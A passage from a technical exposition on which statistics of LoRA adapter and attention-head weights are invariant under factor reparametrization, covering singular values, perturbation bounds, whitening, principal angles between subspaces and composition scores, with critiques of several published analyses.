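Singular values also transferred poorly between ranks. Putterman and colleagues trained predictors on adapters of rank 4 and tested them on ranks from 1 to 32. The predictor that used the product mostly kept its accuracy, except at rank 1. The predictor that used singular values did not generalize as well. Because its input size was fixed, the researchers had to truncate the list of singular values or pad it with zeros.

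### Norms and effective rank

The norm of the product is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. For singular values of 3 and 1, the norm is √10 ≈ 3.16. Two singular values of √5 ≈ 2.24 give the same norm, but the layer then acts equally strongly in both directions.

Effective rank measures this spread. One version, the participation ratio, is

(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

One common definition of effective rank squares the sum of the squared singular values and divides by the sum of their fourth powers. The result equals r when all r singular values are the same and approaches 1 when one dominates. For singular values of 3 and 1, it is 1.22. Another common definition divides the singular values by their sum, treats the results as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy, which gives 1.75 for the same two values. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to use unless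 the report also gives the definition. Neither version depends on overall scale, so doubling an adapter changes its norm but not its effective rank.

### Which statistics of the factors survive

All the quantities so far were computed from the product. People often compute statistics from B or A directly, and many of these are invariant under only some gauge transformations. The next table lists four kinds of transformation: reordering the r components (permutation), multiplying B by c and dividing A by c (uniform scaling), applying an element of O(r), and applying any G in GL(r). "Up to order" means the values stay the same but their order can change.

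| Quantity | Permutation | Uniform scaling | O(r) | GL(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of B | no | no | no | no |
| Length of each column of B | up to order | no | no | no |
| Cosines between columns of B | up to order | yes | no | no |
| Length of column i of B times length of row i of A | up to order | yes | no | no |
| Norm of B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Singular values of B | yes | no | yes | no |
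| Ratios between singular values of B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Norm of B times norm of A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Norm of A times norm of its gradient | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosines between keys in head space | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rank, column space and projector of B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BA and everything computed from it | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Rotations alone are enough to make any interpretation of separate components unreliable. If A has rows (3,0,0) and (0,1,0), rotating the inner dimension by 45 degrees changes them to (2.12, 0.71, 0) and (−2.12, 0.71, 0). The cosine between the rows goes from 0 to −0.8, and their lengths go from 3 and 1 to 2.24 each, but the singular values of A are still 3 and 1.

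A statistic can also appear invariant because the test was too narrow. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proposes a score for attention heads that takes little compute and multiplies the norm of each weight block by the norm of its gradient. The score gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests on text classifiers, but those tests used only scalings, and a general G can change the score.

The singular values of a single factor depend on the gauge. In a head without rotary encoding, a gauge change can replace W_K by G⁻¹W_K with G = (W_K W_Kᵀ)^½, which makes all its singular values equal to 1. For example, a query factor diag(1, 100) and a key factor diag(1, 0.01) have the identity as their product. The key factor looks almost one-dimensional, but the head uses both directions equally. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* compares heads by their products, but it also reports that individual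 key matrices concentrate most of their weight in a few singular directions. This concentration may still be an interesting result of training, but it does not show that the head's attention rule has low effective rank.

Yao and colleagues compile a similar table for activations, in which principal angles survive rotations and uniform scaling but not general invertible maps. That is consistent with the table here, because their maps act on the space that contains the subspaces, such as the residual stream, whereas G acts only on the inner dimension. G therefore changes the basis of a factor subspace but not the subspace itself.

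### Why one factor alone has only a subspace

B and BG have the same projector, as the calculation after the small example showed. Conversely, if two matrices of the same shape have the same projector, one equals the other times an invertible G. The projector therefore contains all the gauge-invariant information about B that can be obtained without using A.

*Claim.* Let B and B′ be d × r matrices with independent columns. Their projectors P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ and P′ = B′(B′ᵀB′)⁻¹B′ᵀ are equal exactly when B′ = BG for some G in GL(r).

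*Proof.* If B′ = BG, the projectors agree by the earlier calculation. Suppose conversely that P′ = P. Since P′B′ = B′, it follows that B′ = PB′ = BG with G = (BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀB′. B′ has rank r, and BG cannot have a higher rank than G. So G has rank r and is invertible. ∎

Any gauge-invariant function of B alone therefore depends only on the column space of B. A norm, an angle between columns or a measure of spread for B is invariant only if it is the same for all factors with that column space. Recovering strengths also requires A. Similarly, any gauge-invariant function of A alone depends only on the row space of A, whose projector is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

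Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, use the invariance of the projectors to design a training method. In its ideal form, the method computes each change to the product from the two projectors and the gradient with respect to the product, so equivalent pairs of factors give the same change. They contrast it with Spectron, which sets its step size from the norms of the current factors. When they rescaled the factors in experiments on small language models, the curve of loss against learning rate hardly moved for their method, while Spectron was sensitive to the scaling. This matches the table, where factor norms are not invariant under uniform scaling.

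### Invariants that the function does not determine

If both factors have full rank, every gauge-invariant quantity is a function of the product. If either factor lacks full rank, a quantity can be unchanged by every G in GL(r) and still differ between two pairs of factors with the same product.

Let B have the columns e₁ and e₂, and let A have the rows (3,0,0) and (0,0,0). The product BA is 3e₁e₁ᵀ. The second column of B is multiplied by the zero row of A, so replacing that column with e₃ leaves the product unchanged. But the projector onto the column space of B changes from diag(1, 1, 0) to diag(1, 0, 1). G never changes this projector, so no G relates the two pairs. The column space of B is therefore gauge-invariant, but the network's function does not determine it.

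When A has rank below r, the column space of B can change without changing the product BA. Some nonzero vector z satisfies zᵀA = 0, so (B + nzᵀ)A = BA for any vector n. The product determines only its own column space, which always lies inside the column space of B. If B has independent columns, the two spaces are equal only when A has rank r.

Ferry and colleagues describe the general case, in which the product may have rank below r. Pairs with the same product can then fall into several groups, and no G maps a pair in one group to a pair in another. In their example, some columns of B are zero and the matching rows of A are arbitrary. Those rows change the row space of A and can even change its rank, but they don't affect the output.

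The extreme case is a LoRA adapter at the start of training, when B is zero and A is random. The row space of A is gauge-invariant, but one cannot recover it from the function because the product BA is zero.

It still affects what happens next. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. The gradient for A is BᵀZ = 0, and the gradient for B is ZAᵀ. After one step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the product is

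−ηZAᵀA.

The adapter's first update changes the layer's output only for inputs with a component in the row space of A. The random choice of A therefore limits what the adapter can learn in its first step, even though A does not affect the network's function before training. Replacing A by G⁻¹A keeps this limit but generally changes the update, because the factor AᵀA in the update becomes Aᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹A.

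Trained adapters rarely have an exact rank below r, because rounding and small updates leave tiny nonzero singular values. As in the 0.001 example, a subspace of full dimension r then includes directions that have almost no effect. For claims about the function, it is safer to compute the column and row spaces from the product and keep only directions whose singular values exceed a stated threshold. The threshold should be a fraction of the largest singular value if the overall size of the product has no meaning, as in heads that normalize their queries and keys. The remaining directions in the column space of B may reflect how training went, but they have little or no effect on what the network computes.

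## Computing singular values and directions, and the inner products they assume

Applying such a threshold requires the singular values of BA. One can compute the singular value decomposition directly from the factors, without forming the product, which has far more entries than they do. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters so that a network trained to predict facts about an adapter receives the same input for every equivalent pair of factors.

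### From the factors to the decomposition

The algorithm twice uses a thin QR decomposition, which writes a d × r matrix as the product of a d × r matrix with perpendicular unit columns and an r × r matrix with zeros below the diagonal.

1. Compute thin QR decompositions B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get the r × r core K = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the core, K = XΣYᵀ.
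4. Map the directions back to the outer spaces with U = Q_B X and V = Q_A Y.

Substituting these expressions gives

BA = Q_B R_B R_Aᵀ Q_Aᵀ = Q_B XΣYᵀ Q_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors because UᵀU = XᵀQ_BᵀQ_B X = XᵀX = I, and the same holds for V. So this is the singular value decomposition of BA. In the running example, the two pairs of factors lead to this decomposition through different intermediate calculations.

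| Step | (B, A) | (BG, G⁻¹A) |
|---|---|---|
| R_B | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 1], [0, 1]] |
| Columns of Q_A | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0.95, −0.32, 0) and (0.32, 0.95, 0) |
| R_A | [[3, 0], [0, 1]] | [[3.16, −0.32], [0, 0.95]] |
| Core K | [[3, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2.85, 0.95], [−0.32, 0.95]] |
| Singular values of K | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Columns of Y | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95) |
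| Columns of V | e₁ and e₂ | e₁ and e₂ |

Han and colleagues report that their method takes on the order of (d_out + d_in)r² + r³ operations, compared with d_out d_in r for the direct route. The count for the direct route includes only multiplying the factors, and decomposing the dense product takes even longer. Without that decomposition, the two formulas already differ by a factor of 768 when d_out and d_in are 12,288 and r is 8. In their timing test, the median time fell from 73.17 to 0.779 milliseconds, a speedup of about 93 times.

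They also compared the two routes in single precision. The median gap was 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the singular values and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the product. The subspaces agreed less closely, with the smallest cosine for each adapter averaging about 0.99995, or an angle of 0.6 degrees. A few adapters with nearly equal or very small singular values could account for that average.

Badly scaled factors increase rounding error, which grows with the norm of B times the norm of A. This can be far larger than the norm of BA. If each factor has norm 1,000 and BA has norm 1, single precision can leave errors of several percent. Double precision avoids most of this error and takes little extra compute because the matrices are small. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses double precision when decomposing weights.

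The same algorithm works for the OV and QK matrices of attention heads. For a QK matrix with rotary encoding, the core for offset τ is R_B R(τ) R_Aᵀ. The two QR decompositions do not depend on τ, so each new offset requires only an r × r decomposition.

### Summaries of the singular values

The norm used so far is the Frobenius norm, ‖BA‖_F, which also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The operator norm, ‖BA‖, is the largest singular value, σ₁. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* measures the spread of the singular values with an entropy of their squares, which differs from both measures given earlier. It also counts how many directions account for 90 percent of Σσᵢ².

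| Measure | Formula | Value for 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.22 |
| Effective rank from squared values | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ) with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² | 1.38 |
| Effective rank from plain values | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ) with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 1.75 |
| Directions holding 90 percent | smallest sufficient number | 1 |

The first three measures keep this order for any set of singular values, and they are equal only when all the nonzero values are equal. The count in the last row can jump, for example from 1 to 2 when the weaker value rises from 1 to 1.01.

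*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such summaries lose. The researchers want to screen image adapters for child abuse material without generating any images. To develop the method, they trained 957 harmless adapters on seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds and textures. A classifier then predicted the kind of subject from each adapter's weights, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

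| Input to the classifier | Numbers per adapter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of each layer's product | 16 | 0.850 |
| Eight largest singular values of each layer | 128 | 0.959 |
| Leading output direction u₁ of each layer | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Three leading output directions of each layer | 37,440 | 0.985 |

Africa and colleagues found that an update's singular values come within 0.02 of u₁ at identifying its subject, with about one percent as many numbers. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the update's direction, not its magnitude, identifies the subject.

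### Signs and ties

The decomposition leaves the sign of each singular direction arbitrary, because σuvᵀ stays the same if u and v both change sign. This causes problems when comparing or averaging directions. Africa and colleagues join the u₁ vectors of 16 weight matrices into one long vector. If the signs were left free, the same adapter could produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different vectors, so they align the signs first.

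A fixed rule such as "make the entry with the largest absolute value positive" usually works, but it can give nearly opposite vectors for two nearly identical directions. Under this rule, (0.71, −0.70) keeps its sign, while (0.70, −0.71) becomes (−0.70, 0.71). Every rule has this problem for some directions. Rotating u gradually through 180 degrees gives −u, which is the same singular direction, so the chosen sign must flip at some point along the way. Comparing squared cosines or the projectors uuᵀ is safer because neither depends on the sign.

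Equal singular values leave more freedom. Suppose that m of them equal σ, and let U_c and V_c contain their directions. For any O in O(m),

σ(U_c O)(V_c O)ᵀ = σU_c O Oᵀ V_cᵀ = σU_c V_cᵀ,

so the rotated directions are just as valid. The algorithm's answer then depends on the factors again. Take the product 2e₁e₁ᵀ + 2e₂e₂ᵀ, with e₁ and e₂ as the columns of B. The core is 2I, and the algorithm returns e₁ and e₂. If G is a rotation by 45 degrees, the core is still 2I, but the algorithm returns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0).

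Han and colleagues acknowledge both ambiguities. They also state that a fixed sign and ordering convention makes the decomposition identical for all equivalent factors. This is true only if the singular values are distinct. Trained weights almost never have exactly equal singular values, but nearly equal ones have similar effects.

### How far a small change can turn a direction

Let E be a change in the product. It could come from rounding, from a few more training steps, or from anything else that a claim about the weights should survive. Each singular value moves by at most ‖E‖. The directions can move much further. Adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix has these effects:

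- For diag(3, 1), the singular directions turn by 0.14 degrees.
- For diag(1.005, 0.995), they turn by 22.5 degrees.

What matters is the gap between neighboring singular values. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version of Wedin's theorem, the standard result. Compare the subspace spanned by the k leading directions before and after the change, and let θ be the largest principal angle between the two subspaces. For k = 1 this is just the angle between the old and new directions. If ‖E‖ < σ_k − σ_{k+1}, the theorem implies

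sin θ ≤ √2 ‖E‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1} − ‖E‖)

on both the input and the output side. For diag(3, 1) the bound is 0.2 degrees. For diag(1.005, 0.995) the right side is 1.41, which rules nothing out.

Only the gap matters here. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) notes, for the related theorem on symmetric matrices, that it makes no difference whether the directions below the gap are noise or weaker signal. A direction in the middle of the list needs a gap on both sides to be stable. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) points out that a leading subspace can therefore be stable while the nearly tied directions inside it are not.

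Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the movement of any block of consecutive directions, from the i-th to the j-th. With m = j − i + 1, the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles is at most

2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖) √m ‖E‖ / min(σ²ᵢ₋₁ − σ²ᵢ, σ²ⱼ − σ²ⱼ₊₁).

The bound uses only the gaps between the original matrix's singular values. For i = 1, no value lies above the block, so σ₀ is treated as infinite. For a block that ends at the last nonzero singular value, Yu and colleagues set the next squared value to minus infinity, which fails for low-rank matrices. For example, changing diag(ε, 0) to diag(0, ε) rotates the only direction with a nonzero singular value by 90 degrees, but the bound would be zero. Setting the next value to zero instead fixes this. The stability of an adapter's weakest direction is therefore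 limited by how far its singular value is from zero.

These bounds cover the worst possible E, and random noise usually does less harm. Wedin's bound becomes loose or uninformative when the gap is close to the noise level, and *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) gives sharper results for random noise. Independent noise on every entry of a 768 × 768 matrix has an operator norm of only about 7 percent of its Frobenius norm. This may help explain a test by Africa and colleagues, in which noise as large as the weights lowered the score for recognizing the age of the people in the training images only from 0.992 to 0.985. Further training is not random and can concentrate its change in a few directions, which makes the two norms close. The input and output sides can also differ in stability, and *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications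 to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) bounds them separately.

The remedy is to report nearly tied directions together. If the singular values are 5, 4.9, 4.8 and 1, and the relevant ‖E‖ is about 0.2, the first three form a cluster. One can report the cluster's projectors U_cU_cᵀ and V_cV_cᵀ instead of three separate directions. The projectors omit how inputs pair with outputs, but the block U_cΣ_cV_cᵀ includes it. This block equals U_cU_cᵀBA, so it is stable whenever the cluster's projector is. If the singular values fall smoothly with no clear gap, any cut is partly arbitrary, and a claim about a single direction should come with an estimate of how far that direction could turn.

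### Normalization gains and the choice of lengths

The largest singular value of a matrix M is the greatest length an output can have when the input has length 1. Both lengths use the ordinary Euclidean inner product in the coordinates of the stored weights. Rotating those coordinates does not change the singular values, since (OM)ᵀ(OM) = MᵀM for any rotation O. *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to separate singular values from singular vectors, which depend on the chosen input and output frames. Stretching a coordinate changes both the singular values and the singular vectors.

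Normalization layers make such stretching routine. Before a head or an adapter reads the residual stream, the network typically divides the vector by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Let n be the vector after the division and D the diagonal matrix of gains. The layer computes

BA(Dn) = (BAD)n.

One can therefore replace A by AD and set every gain to 1, provided that all other weights applied to the same vector also absorb D. This is called folding, and it does not change the network's function. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* mentions this kind of preprocessing as a way to simplify weights.

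In the running example, suppose the second gain is 4 and the others are 1. Folding the gains into the product changes it from diag(3, 1, 0) to diag(3, 4, 0), so the strongest input direction changes from e₁ to e₂. This change does not come from the choice of B and A. Both directions are correct, the first for inputs measured after the gain and the second for inputs measured before it.

Folding lets one compare what earlier layers write to the residual stream with what a head reads, because those layers write before the gain is applied. It also leaves a normalization that only divides by length, which singles out the Euclidean inner product. A change of residual basis can pass through this division only if it multiplies all lengths by the same number, so it must be a rotation times a scaling. These changes preserve angles and ratios of singular values. The Euclidean inner product is therefore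 a reasonable default, but longer vectors do not necessarily matter more to the network's predictions.

Including a bias involves a similar choice of scale. *Beyond Components* (2025) appends a constant coordinate to the input and the bias as a column to the matrix, so that one decomposition covers both. Suppose the matrix is diag(3, 1) and the bias is (0, 4). With a constant of 1, the extended matrix has singular values 4.12 and 3, and the larger one corresponds to the second output. With a constant of 10 and a bias column of (0, 0.4), the function is the same, but the singular values are 3 and 1.08, and the larger one corresponds to the first output.

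### Why OV and QK matrices transform differently

An OV matrix N maps one residual-stream vector to another, so the change of basis x = Sx̃ turns N into S⁻¹NS. A QK matrix M takes two residual-stream vectors and returns a score, x_iᵀMx_j, so the same change turns M into SᵀMS.

The first rule preserves eigenvalues for any invertible S. An eigenvector of N is a direction that the head writes back multiplied by a number, and that fact does not depend on the basis. For example, S = diag(1, 4) turns

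N = [[3, 1], [0, 1]] into S⁻¹NS = [[3, 4], [0, 1]].

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1 both times, while the singular values change from 3.18 and 0.94 to 5.06 and 0.59. Under the second rule, S = diag(1, 4, 1) turns the QK matrix diag(3, 1, 0) into diag(3, 16, 0), so its eigenvalues change too. The second rule preserves a QK matrix's rank and the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2.

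Folding a gain D into an OV matrix N replaces N by ND. This affects only the input side, so it is not a change of basis and can change the eigenvalues. The folded matrix is the appropriate one because its inputs and outputs both use coordinates from before the gain.

Eigenvalues also take little compute. If BAx = λx and λ is not zero, multiplying by A gives (AB)(Ax) = λ(Ax), so the nonzero eigenvalues of BA are those of the r × r matrix AB. A gauge transformation changes AB to G⁻¹(AB)G, which has the same eigenvalues. However, eigenvalues can be far less stable than singular values. The matrix [[0, 1000], [0, 0]] has only zero eigenvalues. Changing its lower-left entry to 0.001 makes them 1 and −1, while no singular value moves by more than 0.001.

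A basis change also transforms the directions a layer reads and writes differently. If every vector h becomes Ch, a written direction u becomes Cu, but a direction w that the layer reads through the dot product wᵀh must become C⁻ᵀw to keep that product the same. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that converts reading directions into writing directions consistently under all such C sends everything to zero. An inner product provides a conversion, but it is consistent only under basis changes that preserve that inner product.

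Suppose one head writes along (1, 1) and another reads along (1, 1). Rescaling the second coordinate by 4 multiplies the second entry of the write vector by 4 and divides that of the read vector by 4, giving (1, 4) and (1, 0.25). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.47. Whether the heads use "the same direction" therefore depends on the basis, even though the effect of one on the other does not.

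### The audit table

Yao and colleagues compile a table of activation measurements, sorted by the largest set of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged. The right-hand column below extends their table to weight products, with coordinate changes on the outer spaces.

| Coordinate changes | Activation measurements that survive | Weight measurements that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus shifts | exact rank, span, dimension of an intersection, canonical correlations | rank of BA, whether one factor subspace contains another, eigenvalues of an OV matrix |
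| Rotations and one overall scaling, plus shifts | principal directions, effective rank, participation ratio, cosines, principal angles | singular directions, effective rank, participation ratio, ratios of singular values, principal angles |
| Rotations, plus shifts | norms, distances, rank above an absolute threshold, reconstruction error | singular values, Frobenius norm, rank above an absolute threshold |

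Shifts do not affect the quantities in the right-hand column, because they change the biases but not the product. Directions and subspaces are preserved in the sense that they transform with the coordinates. OV eigenvalues stay the same only if the input and output sides use the same map.

Yao and colleagues hold that a claim has more content the more changes it holds under. Measurements from a lower row are legitimate, but claims based on them hold only relative to an inner product, which the analyst should name. A pipeline is usually only as general as its most restrictive step. Their example is SVCCA, a method for comparing networks. Its first step discards weak singular directions and is not invariant under all invertible maps, although its second step is.

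### Weighting by the inputs that occur

One alternative is to let the data set the inner product. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x that reach the layer, and choose S with SSᵀ = C. If M′ approximates M, the average squared error in the output is

tr((M − M′)C(M − M′)ᵀ) = ‖(M − M′)S‖_F².

*Zero Sum SVD* (2026) uses this identity to compress language models. The best approximation of a given rank comes from the singular value decomposition of MS, not of M. The algorithm above still works with AS in place of A. *Zero Sum SVD* adds a small multiple of the identity to C to keep the calculation stable, then computes S by a Cholesky factorization.

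This weighting removes the dependence on folding, because folding replaces M by MD and S by D⁻¹S, which leaves MS unchanged. If the second coordinate of n typically has size 0.1 and the others size 1, with no correlations, then the weighted matrix is diag(3, 0.4, 0) whether or not one folds in the gain of 4, and its leading singular direction is e₁.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) notes that the input directions of MS belong to the whitened space, where inputs have equal variance in every direction. Such a direction v can be mapped back to the original space in two ways, depending on the purpose. S⁻ᵀv is the direction with which the layer reads its input, and Sv is the corresponding input pattern.

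A theorem in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) shows why the difference matters. It concerns a head trained to attend exactly when feature x₁ is present in the query token and feature y₁ is present in the key token. After training, the QK matrix has rank 1, and its query-side singular direction is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁, where Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all features x that can occur in the query token. The key-side direction follows the same rule.

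For example, let the possible query features be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ is proportional to (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from x₁ and perpendicular to x₂. The head reads along this direction because it responds to x₁ and ignores x₂. Multiplying the direction by Σ_X recovers x₁ up to scale, and mapping back with S does the same when C is proportional to Σ_X. No correction is needed if the features are spread evenly in all directions. It was also unnecessary in the toy models of Franco and colleagues, because the features that the head used became nearly perpendicular to the others during training, so the plain singular directions matched the features used.

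Weighting by C makes the result depend on a sample of text, so it no longer describes the weights alone. C also includes the average input, which can dominate the leading direction unless one subtracts it. The inner product can instead come from the model itself. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries both the ordinary inner product and one based on the covariance of the token embeddings, the vectors a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Yao and colleagues report the objection that angles measured this way may mean little, because whitening can itself make directions nearly perpendicular.

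Weighting by ordinary inputs can also hide behavior that an analyst is looking for. Suppose an adapter responds strongly to a rare trigger phrase that the sample does not contain. C then gives the trigger's direction almost no weight, but the strong response still appears in the plain singular values of BA.

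## Comparing factor subspaces by principal angles and Grassmannian distances

We can find out what two components of a network share by comparing their factor subspaces. The decomposition of a single product does not show, for example, whether an earlier head writes to directions that a later head reads, or whether two heads read the same part of the residual stream. Gauge transformations do not change these subspaces, so the comparison gives the same result for every equivalent pair of factors.

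### Computing the principal angles

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the two that formed the first. Repeating this for two r-dimensional subspaces gives r angles between 0 and 90 degrees, in increasing order.

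For two factors B and B′ with independent columns, the calculation has three steps:

1. Orthonormalize each factor with a thin QR decomposition, as in the previous section, to get U from B and U′ from B′.
2. Form the r × r matrix UᵀU′.
3. Compute its singular values, which are the cosines of the principal angles.

The singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles because every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Ug for a unit vector g, and every unit vector in the second has the form U′g′. The cosine of the angle between them is gᵀ(UᵀU′)g′, whose maximum is the largest singular value of UᵀU′. Restricting g and g′ to directions perpendicular to those already chosen gives the next singular value. Choosing a different orthonormal basis for the first subspace replaces U with UO, where O is in O(r). This multiplies UᵀU′ on the left by Oᵀ, which doesn't change its singular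 values. Row spaces can be compared the same way using the transposed factors.

Take the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂ and the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂/2 + 0.866e₃. Both bases are already orthonormal, so

UᵀU′ = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]].

The cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share the line along e₁, and one is tilted from the other by 60 degrees around that line.

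Cosines are a poor way to measure very small angles. The cosine of 0.02 degrees differs from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is close to the rounding error of single precision. For nearly identical subspaces, the sines are a better choice. They are the singular values of U′ − UUᵀU′.

### Four ways to summarize the angles

The Grassmannian is the space whose points are the subspaces of a given dimension. Any distance on it that stays the same when both subspaces rotate together is a function of the principal angles between them. The table lists three such distances and one similarity measure, with their values for three pairs of planes.

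| Measure | Formula | 0° and 60° | 0° and 90° | 45° and 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic distance | √(θ₁² + … + θᵣ²), in radians | 1.05 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Chordal distance | √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θᵣ) | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Projection distance | sin θᵣ, for the largest angle | 0.87 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Projection kernel | cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θᵣ | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path on the Grassmannian from one subspace to the other. As a single principal angle approaches 90 degrees, the geodesic distance keeps growing at a constant rate, while the chordal distance levels off. For small angles, the two distances are nearly equal.

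The projection distance depends only on the worst-matched direction. It equals 1 whenever one direction in the first subspace is perpendicular to the whole second subspace, even if all the others match perfectly. The names of these distances are not standard, and some authors use "projection distance" for the chordal distance. Wedin's bound in the previous section applies to the projection distance as defined here, and the bound by Yu and colleagues applies to the chordal distance.

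The projection kernel, tr(PP′), measures the overlap between two subspaces with projectors P and P′. If the subspaces are spanned by subsets of the same orthonormal basis, the kernel equals the number of basis vectors they share. It is also the sum of the squared entries of UᵀU′, so computing it doesn't require finding the angles. The kernel and the squared chordal distance add up to r, so they contain the same information.

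The last two columns of the table show that a single number can be the same for different arrangements of planes. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a kernel of 1, and so do two planes whose principal angles are both 45 degrees, though they share no direction. The full list of angles distinguishes the two cases.

### Skipping the orthonormalization

Without the first step, the singular values are not cosines. If B has the columns 2e₁ and e₂, and the first row of A is halved to compensate, the network and the plane do not change. But the singular values of BᵀU′ become 2 and 0.5, and no angle has a cosine of 2. Doubling the vector e₂/2 + 0.866e₃ in the second basis instead makes both singular values 1. This mistake is harder to notice because two identical planes would also give 1 and 1.

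A gauge transformation of each component turns BᵀB′ into GᵀBᵀB′G′. If BᵀB′ is invertible, suitable choices of G and G′ can turn it into any other invertible matrix, so its singular values can be any positive numbers.

Yao and colleagues identify a published analysis with this problem. Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, treats the heads of a layer as estimators of the same quantity. Averaging them reduces error most when their errors are uncorrelated, and Fokoué argues that this depends on the principal angles between their key subspaces. The analysis takes the cosines of these angles to be the singular values of

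W_KᵀW_K′/d_head,

with each key matrix written so that its columns lie in the input space. It does not orthonormalize the matrices first. The formula is correct only if the columns of each matrix are perpendicular and have length √d_head. For two identical heads with orthonormal columns and a head dimension of 64, it gives 64 "cosines" of 1/64 instead of 1.

The error carries over to Fokoué's Head Diversity Index, which is 1 minus the average squared Frobenius norm of these matrices over all pairs of heads. The index is meant to run from 0 for identical heads to 1 for perpendicular ones. But multiplying all key weights by c and dividing all query weights by c multiplies the subtracted term by c⁴ without changing the function the layer computes. A small enough c therefore brings the index close to 1 for any set of heads. Repairing the index would require both using true cosines and dividing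 the squared norm by the head dimension. Without the division, identical 64-dimensional heads would score 1 − 64 = −63.

One of Fokoué's conditions, W_KᵀW_K′ = 0, is gauge-invariant because it holds exactly when the two key subspaces are perpendicular. Fokoué's claim that perpendicular key subspaces are best for accuracy is therefore at least well defined, although the proof minimizes only an upper bound on the error.

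### How much random subspaces overlap

Subspaces overlap to some extent by chance, so a kernel value needs a baseline. Let P′ be the projector onto a uniformly random r-dimensional subspace. Its average cannot favor any direction, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix, and because P′ has trace r, the average must be (r/d)I. The expected kernel is therefore

tr(P · (r/d)I) = r²/d.

For two heads of the smallest GPT-2 it is 64²/768 = 5.3, out of a maximum of 64.

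Single angles are even easier to misread. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, but the smallest principal angle between two random 64-dimensional subspaces is only about 56 degrees, because it is the angle between the closest pair of directions they contain. The largest is close to 90 degrees, so the projection distance is nearly useless here.

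*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also derives the approximate spread around this average, which for the smallest GPT-2 is a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the trained model, the average kernel between factors of the same type, such as the query matrices of two heads, is 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above chance. Because the average pair already far exceeds chance, a pair of heads is interesting only if it also stands out from other trained pairs. The researchers advise caution with significance tests, since even the type of pairing closest to the random distribution has a clearly different spread. They suggest developing a baseline from the trained weights.

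The baseline is more useful for comparing types of pairing. The kernels differ most from chance for pairings that have a role in the computation: output matrices with the query, key and value matrices of other heads; query matrices with key matrices; and matrices of the same type. They differ least from chance when one head's value matrix is paired with another head's output matrix.

The figure of 7.65 is also relevant to Fokoué's explanation that heads specialize because training pushes their key subspaces toward being perpendicular. In the smallest GPT-2, the heads of a layer share more directions than random subspaces would. They usually overlap more than the overall average, and for queries and keys the overlap grows with depth. The model does have room for perpendicular key subspaces, since its 12 heads per layer need 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions, exactly the number in the residual stream.

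### The composition score

The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues proposed, measures how strongly one head feeds another. Suppose an earlier head has OV matrix N and a later head has QK matrix M. The later head scores tokens by x_iᵀMx_j. When x_j includes the earlier head's output Nx, the score includes x_iᵀMNx, so the product MN describes how the earlier head affects the later head's keys. The corresponding products are MᵀN for queries and N′N for values, where N′ is the later head's OV matrix. The composition score for keys is

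‖MN‖_F / (‖M‖_F ‖N‖_F),

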